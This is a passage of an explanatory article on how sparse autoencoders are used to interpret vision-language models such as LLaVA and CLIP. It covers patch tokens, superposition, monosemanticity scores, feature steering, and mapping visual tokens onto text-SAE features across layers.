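# What sparse autoencoders reveal about how vision-language models process images

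## How does an image enter a language model, and what does a sparse autoencoder do?

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes both images and text as input. In the most common design, one network converts the image into vectors, which are long lists of numbers, and a language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, uses them to produce a text answer. The model learns these vectors in training, so people have to work out what they represent. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small extra network that helps with this by rewriting a vector as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Researchers hope that each entry will stand for something a person can name, such as stripes or a dog. They first built SAEs for language models, and now also use them on VLMs to study where the model represents the contents of an image and how those representations change from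 layer to layer.

### From pixels to an answer

Much of this research studies one family of models, LLaVA (Large Language and Vision Assistant), which Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Visual Instruction Tuning*. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), an overview of the field, presents LLaVA as the minimal template, consisting of an image encoder, a chat model and a shallow connector between them. Suppose a user gives the later version, LLaVA-1.5, a photo of a zebra in front of a fence and asks what animal it is.

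The model first pads the photo to a square and resizes it to 336 × 336 pixels. The image encoder then cuts it into a 24 × 24 grid of 576 image patches, each 14 pixels on a side. It turns each patch into a vector, and information can pass between any two of these vectors inside the encoder, so the output vector for a patch on the zebra's flank may also carry information about the fence or the whole scene. The encoder outputs 576 vectors of 1,024 numbers each.

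Those vectors are the wrong size for the language model and follow the encoder's conventions, so a small trained network, the projector, converts them. In the larger LLaVA-1.5, it maps each vector of 1,024 numbers to one of 5,120, which *X-LLaVA* (2024) gives as the length of the model's word vectors. The original LLaVA used a single matrix. *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) replaced it with a two-layer network, a multilayer perceptron (MLP), and the smaller model's score on MME, a test of visual perception, rose from 1323.8 to 1355.2. The modest gain suggests that the single matrix already worked nearly as well. The projector handles each patch's vector separately and can't add information about the image. Its outputs have five times as many coordinates as its inputs but only 1,024 degrees of freedom, so the image enters the language model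 in a small part of the available space.

The projector's outputs are the first visual tokens, and the vectors at the same positions in later layers of the language model are also called visual tokens. Their number varies between models. *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026) compares LLaVA-1.5 with InternVL3.5, which starts from a finer grid of 32 × 32 and merges every 2 × 2 block into one token, leaving 256.

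The 576 visual tokens go in front of the question's tokens, and the language model processes them all as one sequence. A word or word piece gets its starting vector from a fixed table, while a visual token's starting vector can take almost any value. *Prisma* (Joseph, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) lists the lack of a standard dictionary of inputs for images as one reason why interpretability tools from language can't be applied to vision unchanged.

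From here on, each position has a running vector, called the residual stream, and every layer adds its output to it. In each layer, attention brings in information from other positions, using learned weights to set how much comes from each, and an MLP then transforms each position separately. In an ordinary language model, attention draws only on earlier positions, so when the image comes before the question, the visual tokens receive nothing from the question. The vectors at the zebra's patches are identical whether the user asks about the animal or the fence, and any selection that depends on the question has to happen at the text positions. Putting the image first is a convention, and when Liu and colleagues trained the original LLaVA, they randomly put the image before or after the first question.

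To produce an answer, the model takes the vector at the last position after the last layer and multiplies it by an output matrix, which gives a score for every entry in its vocabulary. It picks a word piece, appends it and repeats the process. Information about the zebra enters at perhaps a hundred visual tokens, but the model has to produce the word "zebra" at a single later text position. Only attention can move information between these positions.

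LLaVA's image encoder comes from CLIP, which many papers also call a vision-language model, although it can't answer questions. Radford, Kim and colleagues trained CLIP on 400 million images with accompanying texts (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, each of which outputs one vector per input. For a batch of N images and their N texts, training raises the cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two vectors) of the N true pairs and lowers it for the N² − N false ones. Each batch had 32,768 pairs, which makes about a billion comparisons. Radford and colleagues first tried training the model to predict captions word by word, but gave this up because it learned too slowly. LLaVA does generate text, using a language model already trained to do so.

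CLIP is trained only to match whole images with whole texts. This objective doesn't require the vector at a particular patch to describe that patch, yet LLaVA discards the single summary vector and uses the grid of patch vectors. An SAE on CLIP can reveal what the encoder represents, but not how a language model handles it afterwards.

Training the combined model can adjust only the projector and leave the language model frozen, in which case the language model processes images with weights it learned from text alone. Training can also fine-tune the language model's weights, and the model can then develop ways of processing images that it didn't learn from text.

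Liu and colleagues trained LLaVA in two stages. They first trained only the projector, on 595,000 captioned images, and then trained the projector and language model together on 158,000 examples of conversations, descriptions and reasoning about images. Several interpretability studies skip the second stage. For *LATENTLENS*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) combined three language models with three encoders and trained only the projectors. A judge model gave the resulting captions 6.0 out of 10 on average, compared with 8.5 for Qwen2-VL, an ordinary VLM of similar size. The models that used DINOv2, an encoder trained without text, scored 4.4. A frozen language model can therefore work with images, though not as well as a fully trained one. Freezing has one advantage for SAE research, which is that a text SAE, one trained only on a language model's activations on text, still matches the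 network that produced those activations. Fine-tuning changes that network, so the SAE then describes an earlier version of it.

### Neurons and superposition

Before SAEs, the natural way to look for meaning was to take a single neuron, a hidden unit in an MLP layer, and see whether the inputs that made it fire had something in common. OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons in artificial neural networks* (2021) reports that most neurons in one version of CLIP were easy to interpret, including one that responded to a picture of a spider, the written word "spider" and Spider-Man. But other neurons, which researchers call polysemantic, respond to things that seem unrelated. Anthropic (2023) motivated its early SAE work with a neuron in Inception v1, an older image classifier, that responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars.

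The standard explanation is superposition. A research note, *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, defines it as the case where a network represents more sparse features than it has neurons, in nearly orthogonal directions. A feature is sparse if it is absent most of the time. A space of 1,024 dimensions has room for only 1,024 directions at exact right angles, but it has room for vastly more if they can overlap slightly. These overlaps do little harm as long as only a few features are present at once. The drawback is that each neuron takes part in many features, so it is hard to interpret on its own.

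The note distinguishes superposition from polysemanticity in general. For example, a layer of two neurons might represent two features with directions (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8). Both neurons respond to both features, but the features are not in superposition, because there are only two and their directions are at right angles. Rotating the coordinates would give each feature its own axis. If three features share two neurons, no rotation can do this, and describing the features requires a list of more directions than there are neurons.

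This account was widely accepted for years, but as of late 2026 it is disputed. In October, Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire who had helped find some of the standard evidence for it, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this evidence had been misread. Cammarata's view is that the cat-and-car neuron detects a pointed, V-shaped contour that cat faces and car fronts share. A preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B found that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" (a neuron's positive and negative activations, counted separately) had one main function. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, objected that the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. Cammarata concedes that the 90% figure depends on the threshold for what counts as one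 thing.

Other work reaches similar conclusions using different measures. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of features as those SAEs provide, and *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) judged that neurons can be described concisely and predicted. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined what a neuron writes instead of what activates it. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B adds the name "John" for both a question about password-cracking software and one about the fourth Gospel, so its output is consistent even though the questions are unrelated. In the study's samples, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of cases or fewer.

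The argument that SAEs are necessary because individual neurons can't be interpreted has become much weaker. This matters less for visual tokens than it may seem, because a visual token is a vector in the residual stream, which has no neurons. Each neuron has its own nonlinearity, which can encourage training to align a meaning with that neuron. No such step acts on each coordinate of the residual stream separately, so a single coordinate of a visual token would probably mean nothing by itself, even if every neuron had one clear meaning. Researchers would still need a set of directions to describe the vector, and an SAE learns such a set.

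### The sparse autoencoder

An SAE has two layers. Write x for the vector from the model, with d numbers, and let the dictionary have m entries, where m is larger than d. The encoder computes a code z with m numbers, and the decoder turns the code back into an approximation x̂ of the original:

z = ReLU(Ex + b)

x̂ = Dz + c

E and D are matrices, b and c are constant offsets, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Each column of D is the direction of one feature, usually scaled to length one. The matching number in z is the feature's activation, which measures how strongly the feature is present. Training adjusts E, D, b and c over a very large number of vectors so as to make this loss small:

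loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |zₘ|)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the vector and its rebuilt version. The second, the L1 penalty, grows with the total size of the feature activations. Because there are more features than dimensions, infinitely many combinations of features can rebuild the same x, and most of them activate nearly every feature a little. The penalty steers training towards codes in which nearly all entries are zero. The constant λ sets the trade-off between accuracy and sparsity.

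A second type, the TopK SAE, enforces sparsity directly by keeping the k largest activations and setting the rest to zero, so it does not need the penalty. Joseph and colleagues released both types for CLIP. Their SAEs turn a vector of 768 numbers into activations for 49,152 features, and one TopK variant lets 64 of those features be active at a time. This dictionary is large but within the typical range of 10 to 100 times the length of the input given by Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026) in *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*.

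A small example has two dimensions and three features. The decoder directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), which we can imagine stand for "striped", "horse-shaped" and "zebra". The input is x = (1.2, 1.6). The encoder takes the dot product of x with each direction and keeps only the largest, so this is a TopK SAE with k = 1 and no offsets. The dot products are 1.2, 1.6 and 0.6 × 1.2 + 0.8 × 1.6 = 2. The code is therefore (0, 0, 2), and the decoder returns 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6), which reconstructs x exactly with one active feature.

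The code (1.2, 1.6, 0) would have rebuilt x just as exactly, describing it as striped and horse-shaped without the "zebra" feature. Only the L1 penalty separates the two codes. With λ = 0.1, it is 0.2 for the code that uses "zebra" and 0.28 for the other. A sparse code is thus one of several possible descriptions, and training favors it because its penalty is lower. The code doesn't show whether the network itself uses "zebra" or the two parts.

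The L1 penalty also tends to make SAEs underestimate how strongly features are present. If the "zebra" activation drops from its true value of 2 to 1.95, the reconstruction error rises to 0.0025 but the penalty falls by 0.005, so the loss is lowest when the activation is slightly below its true value. This underestimation is one reason for the TopK design.

An input that fits the dictionary less well is not reconstructed exactly. For x = (1, 1), the largest dot product is again with "zebra", at 1.4, and the decoder returns (0.84, 1.12). The squared error is 0.04. Researchers measure this error when they run visual tokens through a text SAE. A large error means that the dictionary of text features represents the information from the image poorly.

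Training gives each SAE feature a direction and an activation, but no label. The usual way to label a feature is to collect the inputs on which it fires most strongly and have a person or a language model describe what they share. For an SAE on an image encoder, those inputs are images, and the description is often ambiguous. As Kravets and colleagues point out, a feature that fires on pictures of dogs could stand for dogs, for one breed or for something the dogs are doing. Text features are easier to label, and ready-made labels exist for them. Kravets and colleagues take theirs from Neuronpedia, a public website that holds descriptions of SAE features. They estimate that making such labels from scratch would take about half a million language-model requests for Gemma-2-2B alone, which is a small model.

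The label "zebra" on a text feature summarises passages of text that activated it, so reusing the label when an image patch activates the feature relies on a guess that the feature means the same thing in both cases. A description of what activates a unit can also miss what the unit does. For example, the automatic description of the "John" neuron that Shone and Dunlap examined does not mention John.

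### Present, readable, used

A label on an active feature is an observation, and to learn what a vector does researchers have to interfere with the model while it runs. Ablation removes a vector, a feature or a whole token, to see what the model loses. Activation patching copies internal vectors from a run on one input into a run on another, to see whether the answer follows them. Attention knockout prevents chosen tokens from attending to chosen other tokens, and so closes one route between positions. Steering adds or subtracts a feature direction during a run in order to change the output. (Transcoders, sparse networks that imitate what an MLP layer computes where an SAE only rebuilds a vector, serve to trace a computation through several layers.)

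These methods test different things: whether information is present in the visual tokens, whether it can be read as language, and whether the model uses it. Much of the apparent disagreement in the literature comes from treating these questions as the same.

The weakest claim is that the information is present in the vectors. Researchers usually test this by training a small classifier, called a probe, on the vectors from a given layer and checking whether it can tell zebras from horses. If it can, the distinction has survived up to that layer. But a strong enough classifier would also find the distinction in the raw pixels, so a successful probe implies little about how the model represents the information.

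Readability is a stricter requirement, because the vector has to resemble something the language model produces for words. The result depends heavily on which vectors are used for comparison. Krojer and colleagues applied three methods to the same 15 VLMs. The logit lens, which passes an intermediate vector through the model's final output layer as if it were ready to become a word, made 24% of visual tokens readable. Comparing visual tokens with the table of starting vectors for words made 32% readable. Their own method, LatentLens, made 68% readable by comparing visual tokens with the vectors that the language model forms for words within sentences, drawn from about three million captions. The visual tokens were the same in each measurement, so a low score with the logit lens is poor evidence that they have no counterpart in language.

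The 68% figure, however, depends on a lenient standard. The judge, GPT-5, counted a token as readable if any one of five candidate words fitted, and a word could fit by naming something elsewhere in the image. Its judgments agreed substantially with those of human annotators (a Cohen's kappa of 0.68, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). A text SAE with labels is another way to test whether image tokens are readable, and it has its own standard for what counts as a match.

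If the strongest text feature at a patch on the zebra's flank is labelled "zebra", the token is readable, but observation alone can't show whether the model uses that feature. If steering the feature towards "horse" at the animal's patches changes the answer to "horse", the model was very probably using that direction, or at least can be made to. A failure to change the answer is harder to interpret. If a researcher removes the feature at one patch and the model still answers "zebra", the information may have come from any of the other 575 visual tokens, or from the same token along a direction that isn't in the dictionary.

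## What visual features do sparse autoencoders find in the image encoder?

SAE research on image encoders has concentrated on CLIP, the encoder in LLaVA. It is easy to find striking features in CLIP, such as one for close-up photos of koalas and another for hockey, but hard to tell whether they are typical, because a dictionary can hold tens of thousands of features, too many to inspect individually. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (Pach, Karthik et al., 2025) proposed an automatic score for this purpose, and several later papers use it or respond to it.

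### Scoring a feature by its images

The monosemanticity score measures whether the images that activate a feature resemble each other. A second image encoder, usually DINOv2, turns every image in a large set into a vector, and sₙₘ is the cosine similarity between the vectors of images n and m. Rescaling the feature's activations so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1 gives each image a weight aₙ. The score is the average similarity over all pairs of different images, where each pair counts in proportion to the product of its weights:

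MS = Σ aₙaₘsₙₘ / Σ aₙaₘ

Two photos of zebras might have a similarity of 0.8 to each other, and a photo of a bus might have a similarity of 0.1 to each of them. A feature with weights of 1 and 0.9 on the zebras and 0 on the bus scores 0.8. A feature with a weight of 1 on all three photos scores (0.8 + 0.1 + 0.1)/3, or about 0.33.

The formula in the paper divides by the number of pairs instead of the sum of the weights. According to *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which applies the score to other models, the released code uses the weighted mean. The published numbers only make sense with the weighted mean, because a feature that fires on a few dozen of 50,000 images would otherwise score almost zero.

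To check the score against human judgment, Pach and colleagues showed online workers two grids of 16 images. Each grid held the images that most strongly activated one unit, and the workers chose the grid that looked more focused on a single thing. Across 1,000 such pairs, with three answers each, the majority agreed with the score 79% of the time. Agreement rose from 56%, little better than chance, when the two units' scores differed by less than 0.1 to more than 93% when they differed by more than 0.8. The score also depends on DINOv2's measure of similarity. A feature for the color blue, for example, may fire on cars, birds and bedrooms, and would probably score low even though a person could name it at once.

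Pach and colleagues trained SAEs on summary vectors from the version of CLIP's encoder used in LLaVA-1.5, with dictionaries from 1 to 64 times the length of the vector. The best feature in each dictionary scored at least 0.57, and the best in the widest scored 1.00, while the best single coordinate of the original vector scored 0.01. The average scores are far lower, between 0.03 and 0.23 depending on the layer, the width and the type of SAE, so the koala feature, at 0.9, is an exception.

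The comparison with raw coordinates is weaker evidence for SAE features than it seems. A unit that responds about equally to every image gets a score equal to the average similarity of the whole image set. Raw coordinates are almost never zero, and after rescaling they probably all score near this average, since their mean score is 0.0135 with a spread of only 0.0003. With CLIP instead of DINOv2 as the judge model, raw coordinates score 0.48 and SAE features average 0.52 to 0.63. A score is therefore hard to interpret without its baseline. *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities* (2026) reports scores of 0.492 for vision and 0.869 for language at layer 15 of the VLM Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and concludes that single concepts are harder to learn from images. That may be right, but the gap is hard to interpret unless both scores have the same baseline. *Measuring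 Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) proposes an alternative measure that doesn't need a judge model.

A more serious problem is that sparsity alone may produce much of the score. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings* tested SAEs on location encoders, networks that turn a place on Earth into a vector. SAEs whose decoders stayed frozen during training still achieved 83–87% of the fully trained SAEs' gain over the baseline. If the same holds for CLIP, a high score is weak evidence that training has found the right directions.

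Scores from very wide dictionaries also need careful interpretation. As the width grows from 1 to 64 times the length of the vector, the best score rises to 1.00, but the worst falls from around zero to about −0.1. Both would happen if some features fired on only a handful of images, because two near-duplicates give a perfect score and two unrelated photos can give a negative one. Pach and colleagues found that scores across the dictionary improve until the width reaches 4 times the vector's length and then decline, although the number of high-scoring features keeps growing.

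Making the SAE sparser raises the scores but makes its reconstructions less accurate. With one active feature per image, the average score is 0.37, but the SAE recovers only 31% of the variance in CLIP's vectors. With 50 active features, it recovers 75%, but the average score drops to 0.07. Pach and colleagues settled on 20 active features, which gives an average score of 0.16 and recovers 67% of the variance.

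One of the SAE types Pach and colleagues used, the Matryoshka SAE, also orders its features. It is trained to rebuild the vector as well as possible from the first few features alone, from a larger group that includes them, and so on. This should push broad features into the first group. Pach and colleagues compared the order with biological taxonomy, using iNaturalist, a collection of species photos. They chose nested groups of 3, 16, 69, 359 and 1,536 features to match the numbers of kingdoms, phyla, classes, orders and families in the data. For each feature, they took the 16 images that activated it most strongly and found the depth of the most specific taxonomic group that each pair of species shares, where depth 1 is a kingdom and depth 5 is a family.

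The groups' average depths are 3.33, 2.92, 3.85, 3.86 and 4.06, whereas they would rise from about 1 to about 5 if the groups matched the taxonomy. Later groups are somewhat more specific, but the first three features do not resemble kingdoms.

### One vector per image or one per patch

The summary vector, which CLIP compares with texts, occupies an extra position next to the patches. An SAE trained on this vector gives one list of features per image, which is convenient for studying what CLIP represents about the whole picture but can't show where in the picture a feature comes from. LLaVA discards the summary vector, so Pach and colleagues trained a separate SAE on patch vectors to steer LLaVA's answers.

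In *Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation*, Lim, Choi and colleagues (2024) trained an SAE called PatchSAE on every position of a smaller CLIP encoder (196 patches and the summary vector). Each of its 49,152 features has an activation at every patch, so a researcher can lay a feature's activations over the photo as a 14 × 14 map. One feature fired on the hen in two pictures with different styles and settings, while features for "yellow" and "net" each fired in only one of the pictures. Some features respond to both the picture and the written name of a thing, such as a cake, much like the spider neuron that OpenAI had found. But many of the features that fire rarely and weakly had no recognizable theme.

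Lim and colleagues also tested whether CLIP's own output depends on the features. When CLIP classifies photos by comparing them with sentences that name each possible class, it gets 68.25% of ImageNet's photos right. Replacing the vectors near the end of the encoder with the SAE's reconstructions lowers this to 64.82%. Switching off the features that fire most often for each class then reduces accuracy sharply, whereas switching off the same number of random features has little effect until the number becomes large. The features therefore carry information that CLIP uses to tell the classes apart.

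They then applied the same SAE to a version of CLIP adapted to particular tasks with a few extra trained input vectors. Accuracy on a set of flower species rose from 56% to 88%, but the features strongly active for each class barely changed. Only satellite images had several new features, about four per class. Most of the gain came from a better mapping between existing features and the class names. A model's use of its encoder's features can therefore change a great deal while the features stay the same, so conclusions drawn from the encoder alone call for caution.

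Feature maps are also limited because they show where the encoder stores information about an object, which may not be where the object is in the image. How closely the two locations match differs between encoders such as CLIP and DINOv2.

### From early layers to late ones

Joseph and colleagues released the Prisma collection, which has separate SAEs for each of the 12 layers of one CLIP encoder. In the SAEs for the summary vector, the share of features that ever fire rises from 4% after the first layer to 29% after the seventh, 82% after the ninth and almost 100% after the last. The summary vector starts out identical for every image and takes in information from the patches layer by layer, so early features have little to distinguish.

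For the patches, the share falls from 100% after the first layer to 56% after the last. Joseph and colleagues interpret the two trends as information moving from the patches into the summary. The second trend is shaky, though, because the share is 45% after the second layer and 100% after the eleventh, and the sparsity penalty differs between these SAEs by a factor of up to 100 million.

Joseph and colleagues count 500 or more active features per patch, compared with 12 to 74 per token in SAEs for the language model GPT-2, and conclude that CLIP's representations are much less sparse. But the count depends heavily on how much accuracy is required. Most of their patch SAEs recover 99% of the variance with roughly 750 to 1,000 active features, while the one for the eleventh layer, which has a stronger sparsity penalty, recovers 72% with only 89. They also note that this encoder divides a photo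 into only about 50 patches, so each patch has to cover a lot. Still, their SAEs with 64 or 128 active features continued to mix concepts, which suggests that the difference from language is partly real.

Features also respond to different things at different depths. For one patch in a photo of the Golden Gate Bridge, Lim and colleagues found that the strongest features at layer 2 were hard to interpret, those at layers 5 and 8 responded to a triangular shape, and those at layer 11 responded to the bridge itself. *VisualScratchpad* (Lim, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports features for colors and simple textures in the early layers of a 24-layer CLIP encoder, objects in the middle layers, and whole scenes in the late layers. These descriptions rest on selected examples, but the monosemanticity scores fit them. For one Matryoshka SAE, the average score is 0.05 at layer 11 of 24 and 0.23 at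 layer 22.

In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) switched off features linked to a misleading cue to see whether CLIP would classify better without them. When the cue was blond hair in a gender classification task, layers 7 and 8 worked best, and accuracy for the worst-affected group rose from 77.8% to 81.1%. When the cue was the water or land behind birds, layer 2 worked best, and accuracy for the worst-affected group rose from 22.4% to 24.6%. They hypothesize that diffuse attributes such as backgrounds are easiest to isolate in early layers, before they mix with other attributes. But when they accepted some loss of accuracy in other groups, the best layers became 9 for hair and 5 for backgrounds, so the exact layers deserve little weight.

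In the same study, Joseph and colleagues tested how many features affect CLIP's output by setting one at a time to a very high value at every patch and recording how the image's match with 5,000 words changed. In the last layer, 1,322 of the 12,000 features they tried passed their threshold for steerability, and about 100 pushed all the probability onto a single concept. Steering with features could move the output toward about 550 of the words, compared with only about 50 for raw coordinates. The SAE's advantage here is mostly its size, because it has 64 times as many features as the vector has coordinates, and the proportion that can be steered is similar in both.

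### Local and global features

A feature labeled "dog" may respond to the whole animal or only to a bit of fur. Ro, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Beyond Semantics*, call the area from which a feature gathers evidence its information scope. They started from the known finding that in large image encoders, a few patch vectors, often in plain parts of the background, are unusually long and hold information about the whole image instead of local detail.

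Ro and colleagues test whether a feature responds to local content by comparing its activations on two overlapping crops of a photo. For the CLIP encoder in LLaVA-1.5, they resize the photo to 25 × 25 patches and cut out two crops of 24 × 24, shifted by one patch both across and down. The crops share 23 × 23 patches with identical pixels, which differ only in their surroundings and their position in the frame. A feature that responds to local content should activate on the same shared patches in both crops. To measure the difference, they calculate the earth mover's distance between the two activation maps, which is the least amount of movement that would turn one into the other, and divide it by the diagonal of the shared grid. A feature's Contextual Dependency Score is the average of this value over the five images that activate it most strongly.

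Most features have low scores, but some cluster in separate peaks at high values. Ro and colleagues set a threshold between the two groups and call the low-scoring features local and the high-scoring ones global. In LLaVA-1.5's encoder, 10,445 of 32,768 features (32%) are global, compared with 15% in a version of the same encoder for smaller images. The global features fire mainly on the unusually long vectors. In the smaller-image version, their average activation as a group is 172 on those vectors and 2.7 on ordinary patches.

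Ro and colleagues tested what each group contributes by subtracting it from the patch vectors and training linear classifiers on what remained. The classifiers had two tasks, naming the main object and labeling every region of a scene. The table gives percent accuracy for the first task and overlap with the correct regions for the second, and higher is better for both.

| CLIP encoder | Object: original | Without global | Without local | Regions: original | Without global | Without local |
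|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B/16 | 74.8 | 75.5 | 64.9 | 25.9 | 26.0 | 11.7 |
| L/14 | 80.8 | 81.3 | 78.3 | 26.7 | 26.4 | 13.9 |
| L/14-336px (LLaVA-1.5) | 80.7 | 82.1 | 82.9 | 24.9 | 24.0 | 15.5 |

Labeling regions depends on the local features in every encoder, and the same was true of DINOv2 and two other families. This is partly expected, since global features are hardly active on ordinary patches and removing them changes little there. More surprisingly, the last row shows that removing either group improves object recognition in LLaVA's encoder, so each group must hold enough information to identify the object without the other. An experiment that ablates one feature for an object, assuming it is the only one, could easily miss the second copy.

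The group names slightly overstate what the test measures, which is whether a feature's activation stays in place when its surroundings change. A feature that fired evenly across every image would count as local, even though it isn't, because its two maps would be identical. The result still affects how to interpret patch maps, since a feature that activates on a patch of empty sky may well represent the whole image.

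### Linking features to words in the answer

Most of these experiments examine only the encoder, although Pach and colleagues also used its features to steer LLaVA's answers. VisualScratchpad, an interactive tool, is designed to connect encoder features to the individual words that a VLM writes. Lim and colleagues apply an SAE to layer 18 of the encoder in LLaVA-Next-8B, a successor to LLaVA-1.5. For each word, they take the language model's attention from that word to every visual token and average it over all layers and heads. They multiply each feature's activation at a patch by the attention to that patch and add up the results across patches. Features that are active in regions receiving much attention rank highest, and the user can switch them off and run the model again.

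Related features often compensate for each other, so removing one may have no effect. The tool therefore groups features that follow the same pattern across the words. In a caption of an underwater photo, Lim and colleagues found four such groups, each for a different topic. Removing a group deleted its topic from the caption without changing the rest.

The researchers also used the tool to diagnose why the model said that an elderly person standing with a walking frame was sitting. The model attended to the frame, where features for wheelchairs and sitting were active. After two rounds of removing such features, its answer changed to "standing". This is better evidence than the list of features alone because it shows that the answer depended on them. But this is a single case, and the researchers picked the features after seeing the error. The feature labels are also provisional, since another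 training run might divide the same information differently.

The ranking rests on the assumption that a visual token in the language model still holds what its patch held in the encoder. But the features come from layer 18 of the encoder, while LLaVA-Next takes its vectors from layer 22. The projector then amplifies some directions and shrinks others, and the visual tokens continue to exchange information inside the language model. Lim and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't capture these changes. Ablation doesn't capture them either, because it only compares inputs with outputs. Removing the wheelchair features changed the answer, but the encoder's features can't show whether the language model represented a wheelchair, a seated person or just a loose association with sitting.

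## At what depth do visual tokens match the features of language?

To learn how the language model itself represents an image, researchers can apply SAEs trained on text to its visual tokens. If an SAE can reconstruct a visual token from a few features whose labels fit the image, the token resembles the vectors that the model produces for words. Researchers who ran this test at every layer concluded that the resemblance appears only about two-thirds of the way through the network. Others, using different methods, have found word-like content in visual tokens from the first layer on.

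### Reading visual tokens with a text dictionary

Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025), in *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, built a VLM for this test. They froze CLIP's image encoder and Gemma-2-2B-it, a small 26-layer language model from Google, and trained only a single-matrix projector between them. They used LLaVA-1.5's training data, which include 665,000 examples of instructions and answers. Each image enters the language model as 256 visual tokens ahead of the text.

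The resulting VLM works, but not well. On MME's perception questions it scored 920, compared with 832 for the original LLaVA and 1,506 for LLaVA-1.5. On GQA, which asks about the objects in photos and how they relate, it answered 39.6% of questions correctly, compared with 62.0% for LLaVA-1.5.

At each layer, Venhoff and colleagues ran the visual tokens through an SAE from Gemma Scope, a public collection of text SAEs for the Gemma 2 models. These SAEs were trained on the base version of Gemma-2-2B, but the VLM uses the instruction-tuned version. This mismatch also affects the baseline text, so it can't explain a difference between images and text.

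They calculated two numbers per layer:

error = (1/N) Σ ‖vᵢ − v̂ᵢ‖²

active fraction = (1/N) Σ nᵢ / m

Here vᵢ is visual token i at that layer, v̂ᵢ is the SAE's rebuilt version of it, nᵢ is the number of features active at that token, N is the number of visual tokens and m is the size of the dictionary. If 82 of 16,384 features are active at the average token, the active fraction is 0.005. (The paper calls this number "sparsity", although a higher value means a less sparse code.)

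Reconstruction error is hard to interpret without knowing what fraction of features are active. A dictionary with thousands of directions can reconstruct almost any vector if enough features are active, so a low error alone doesn't show that a visual token fits the dictionary. A visual token fits if it can be reconstructed from a few features about as accurately as a text token can.

To get comparable text, Venhoff and colleagues wrote a text-only version of each example, with the correct answer as background information followed by the question. For the zebra photo, the model would receive a statement that the animal is a zebra, then the question of what animal it is. They measured the error and the active fraction on 5,000 examples.

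Neither number depends on what the features mean, so another test uses their labels. Venhoff and colleagues first discarded every feature that was active on more than 5% of the images, or on more than 0.5% of the text the labels were based on, because features that fire so often are usually uninterpretable. For each image, they then took the three remaining features with the strongest activations anywhere in the image and asked GPT-4o whether any of their labels strongly matched a concept in it. The matching rate is the share of 1,000 examples for which the answer was yes.

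All three measures converged around layer 18 of 26. Before that layer, visual tokens had a high error and a high active fraction, and their strongest features seldom matched the image. Around layer 18, the error and active fraction fell and the matching rate rose steeply. Venhoff and colleagues concluded that the encoder's outputs are fundamentally misaligned with the early layers of the language model.

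If the logit lens had shown visual tokens matching language only in late layers, that would have meant little, because the model's output layer is suited only to vectors from the last few layers. Gemma Scope removes this bias by having a separate SAE for each layer. But each SAE has learned only the features of text at its own layer, so the test can't detect a visual token that resembles text from a different layer.

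Chen, Gallifant and colleagues saw a similar trend in a work-in-progress post about a LLaVA model built on first-generation Gemma. They applied text SAEs to small CIFAR-100 photos and looked for features shared by photos of the same class. For dolphins, the most common feature at layer 0 had a label about cooking recipes and server deployment. At layer 10, about halfway through the network, a feature for underwater animals and marine research appeared in 88 of 100 dolphin photos. At layer 12, 89 of 100 photos of clouds activated a feature labeled as cloud computing. Either that label describes only part of what activates the feature, or visual tokens at this depth activate features tied to the word "cloud" as well as features tied to actual clouds.

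Unlike the other two measures, the matching rate considers only the strongest activations in the image, and these come from very few visual tokens. In models with Gemma-2-2B, Kravets and colleagues found that the strongest activations across all layers came from about five different tokens per image with CLIP and about nine with DINOv2. A high matching rate therefore shows that a few tokens are readable, and a low one could occur even if most of the other tokens were readable.

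### Training the projector to fit the dictionary

Kravets and colleagues repeated these measurements with CLIP, DINOv2 and I-JEPA, another encoder trained without text, and with three frozen language models. After ordinary training, Gemma-2-2B and the larger Gemma-2-9B again showed the late pattern. With DINOv2 and Gemma-2-2B, the curves for images and text met only near the end of the network. In LLaMA-3.1-8B they never met, because the visual tokens' error and active fraction stayed high through every layer and their matching rate stayed low.

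This may reflect how well the projectors had learned their task more than anything particular to LLaMA. For each of the three encoders, the ordinary LLaMA model scored slightly lower on GQA than the one built on Gemma-2-2B, which is about a quarter of the size, even though a larger language model would normally do better.

Kravets and colleagues then changed the training. Their method, VISTA, adds the text SAE's reconstruction error to the usual loss:

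loss = answer loss + (1/|M|) Σ ‖v̂ₗ − vₗ‖²

The answer loss is low when the model predicts the correct words. The second term compares the visual tokens at layer l with their rebuilt versions, averaged over a set of layers M. Kravets and colleagues chose the first five layers. The encoder, the language model and the SAEs all stay frozen, so training can lower the loss only by changing the projector. The projector has to learn outputs that let the model answer questions and can be rebuilt from text features.

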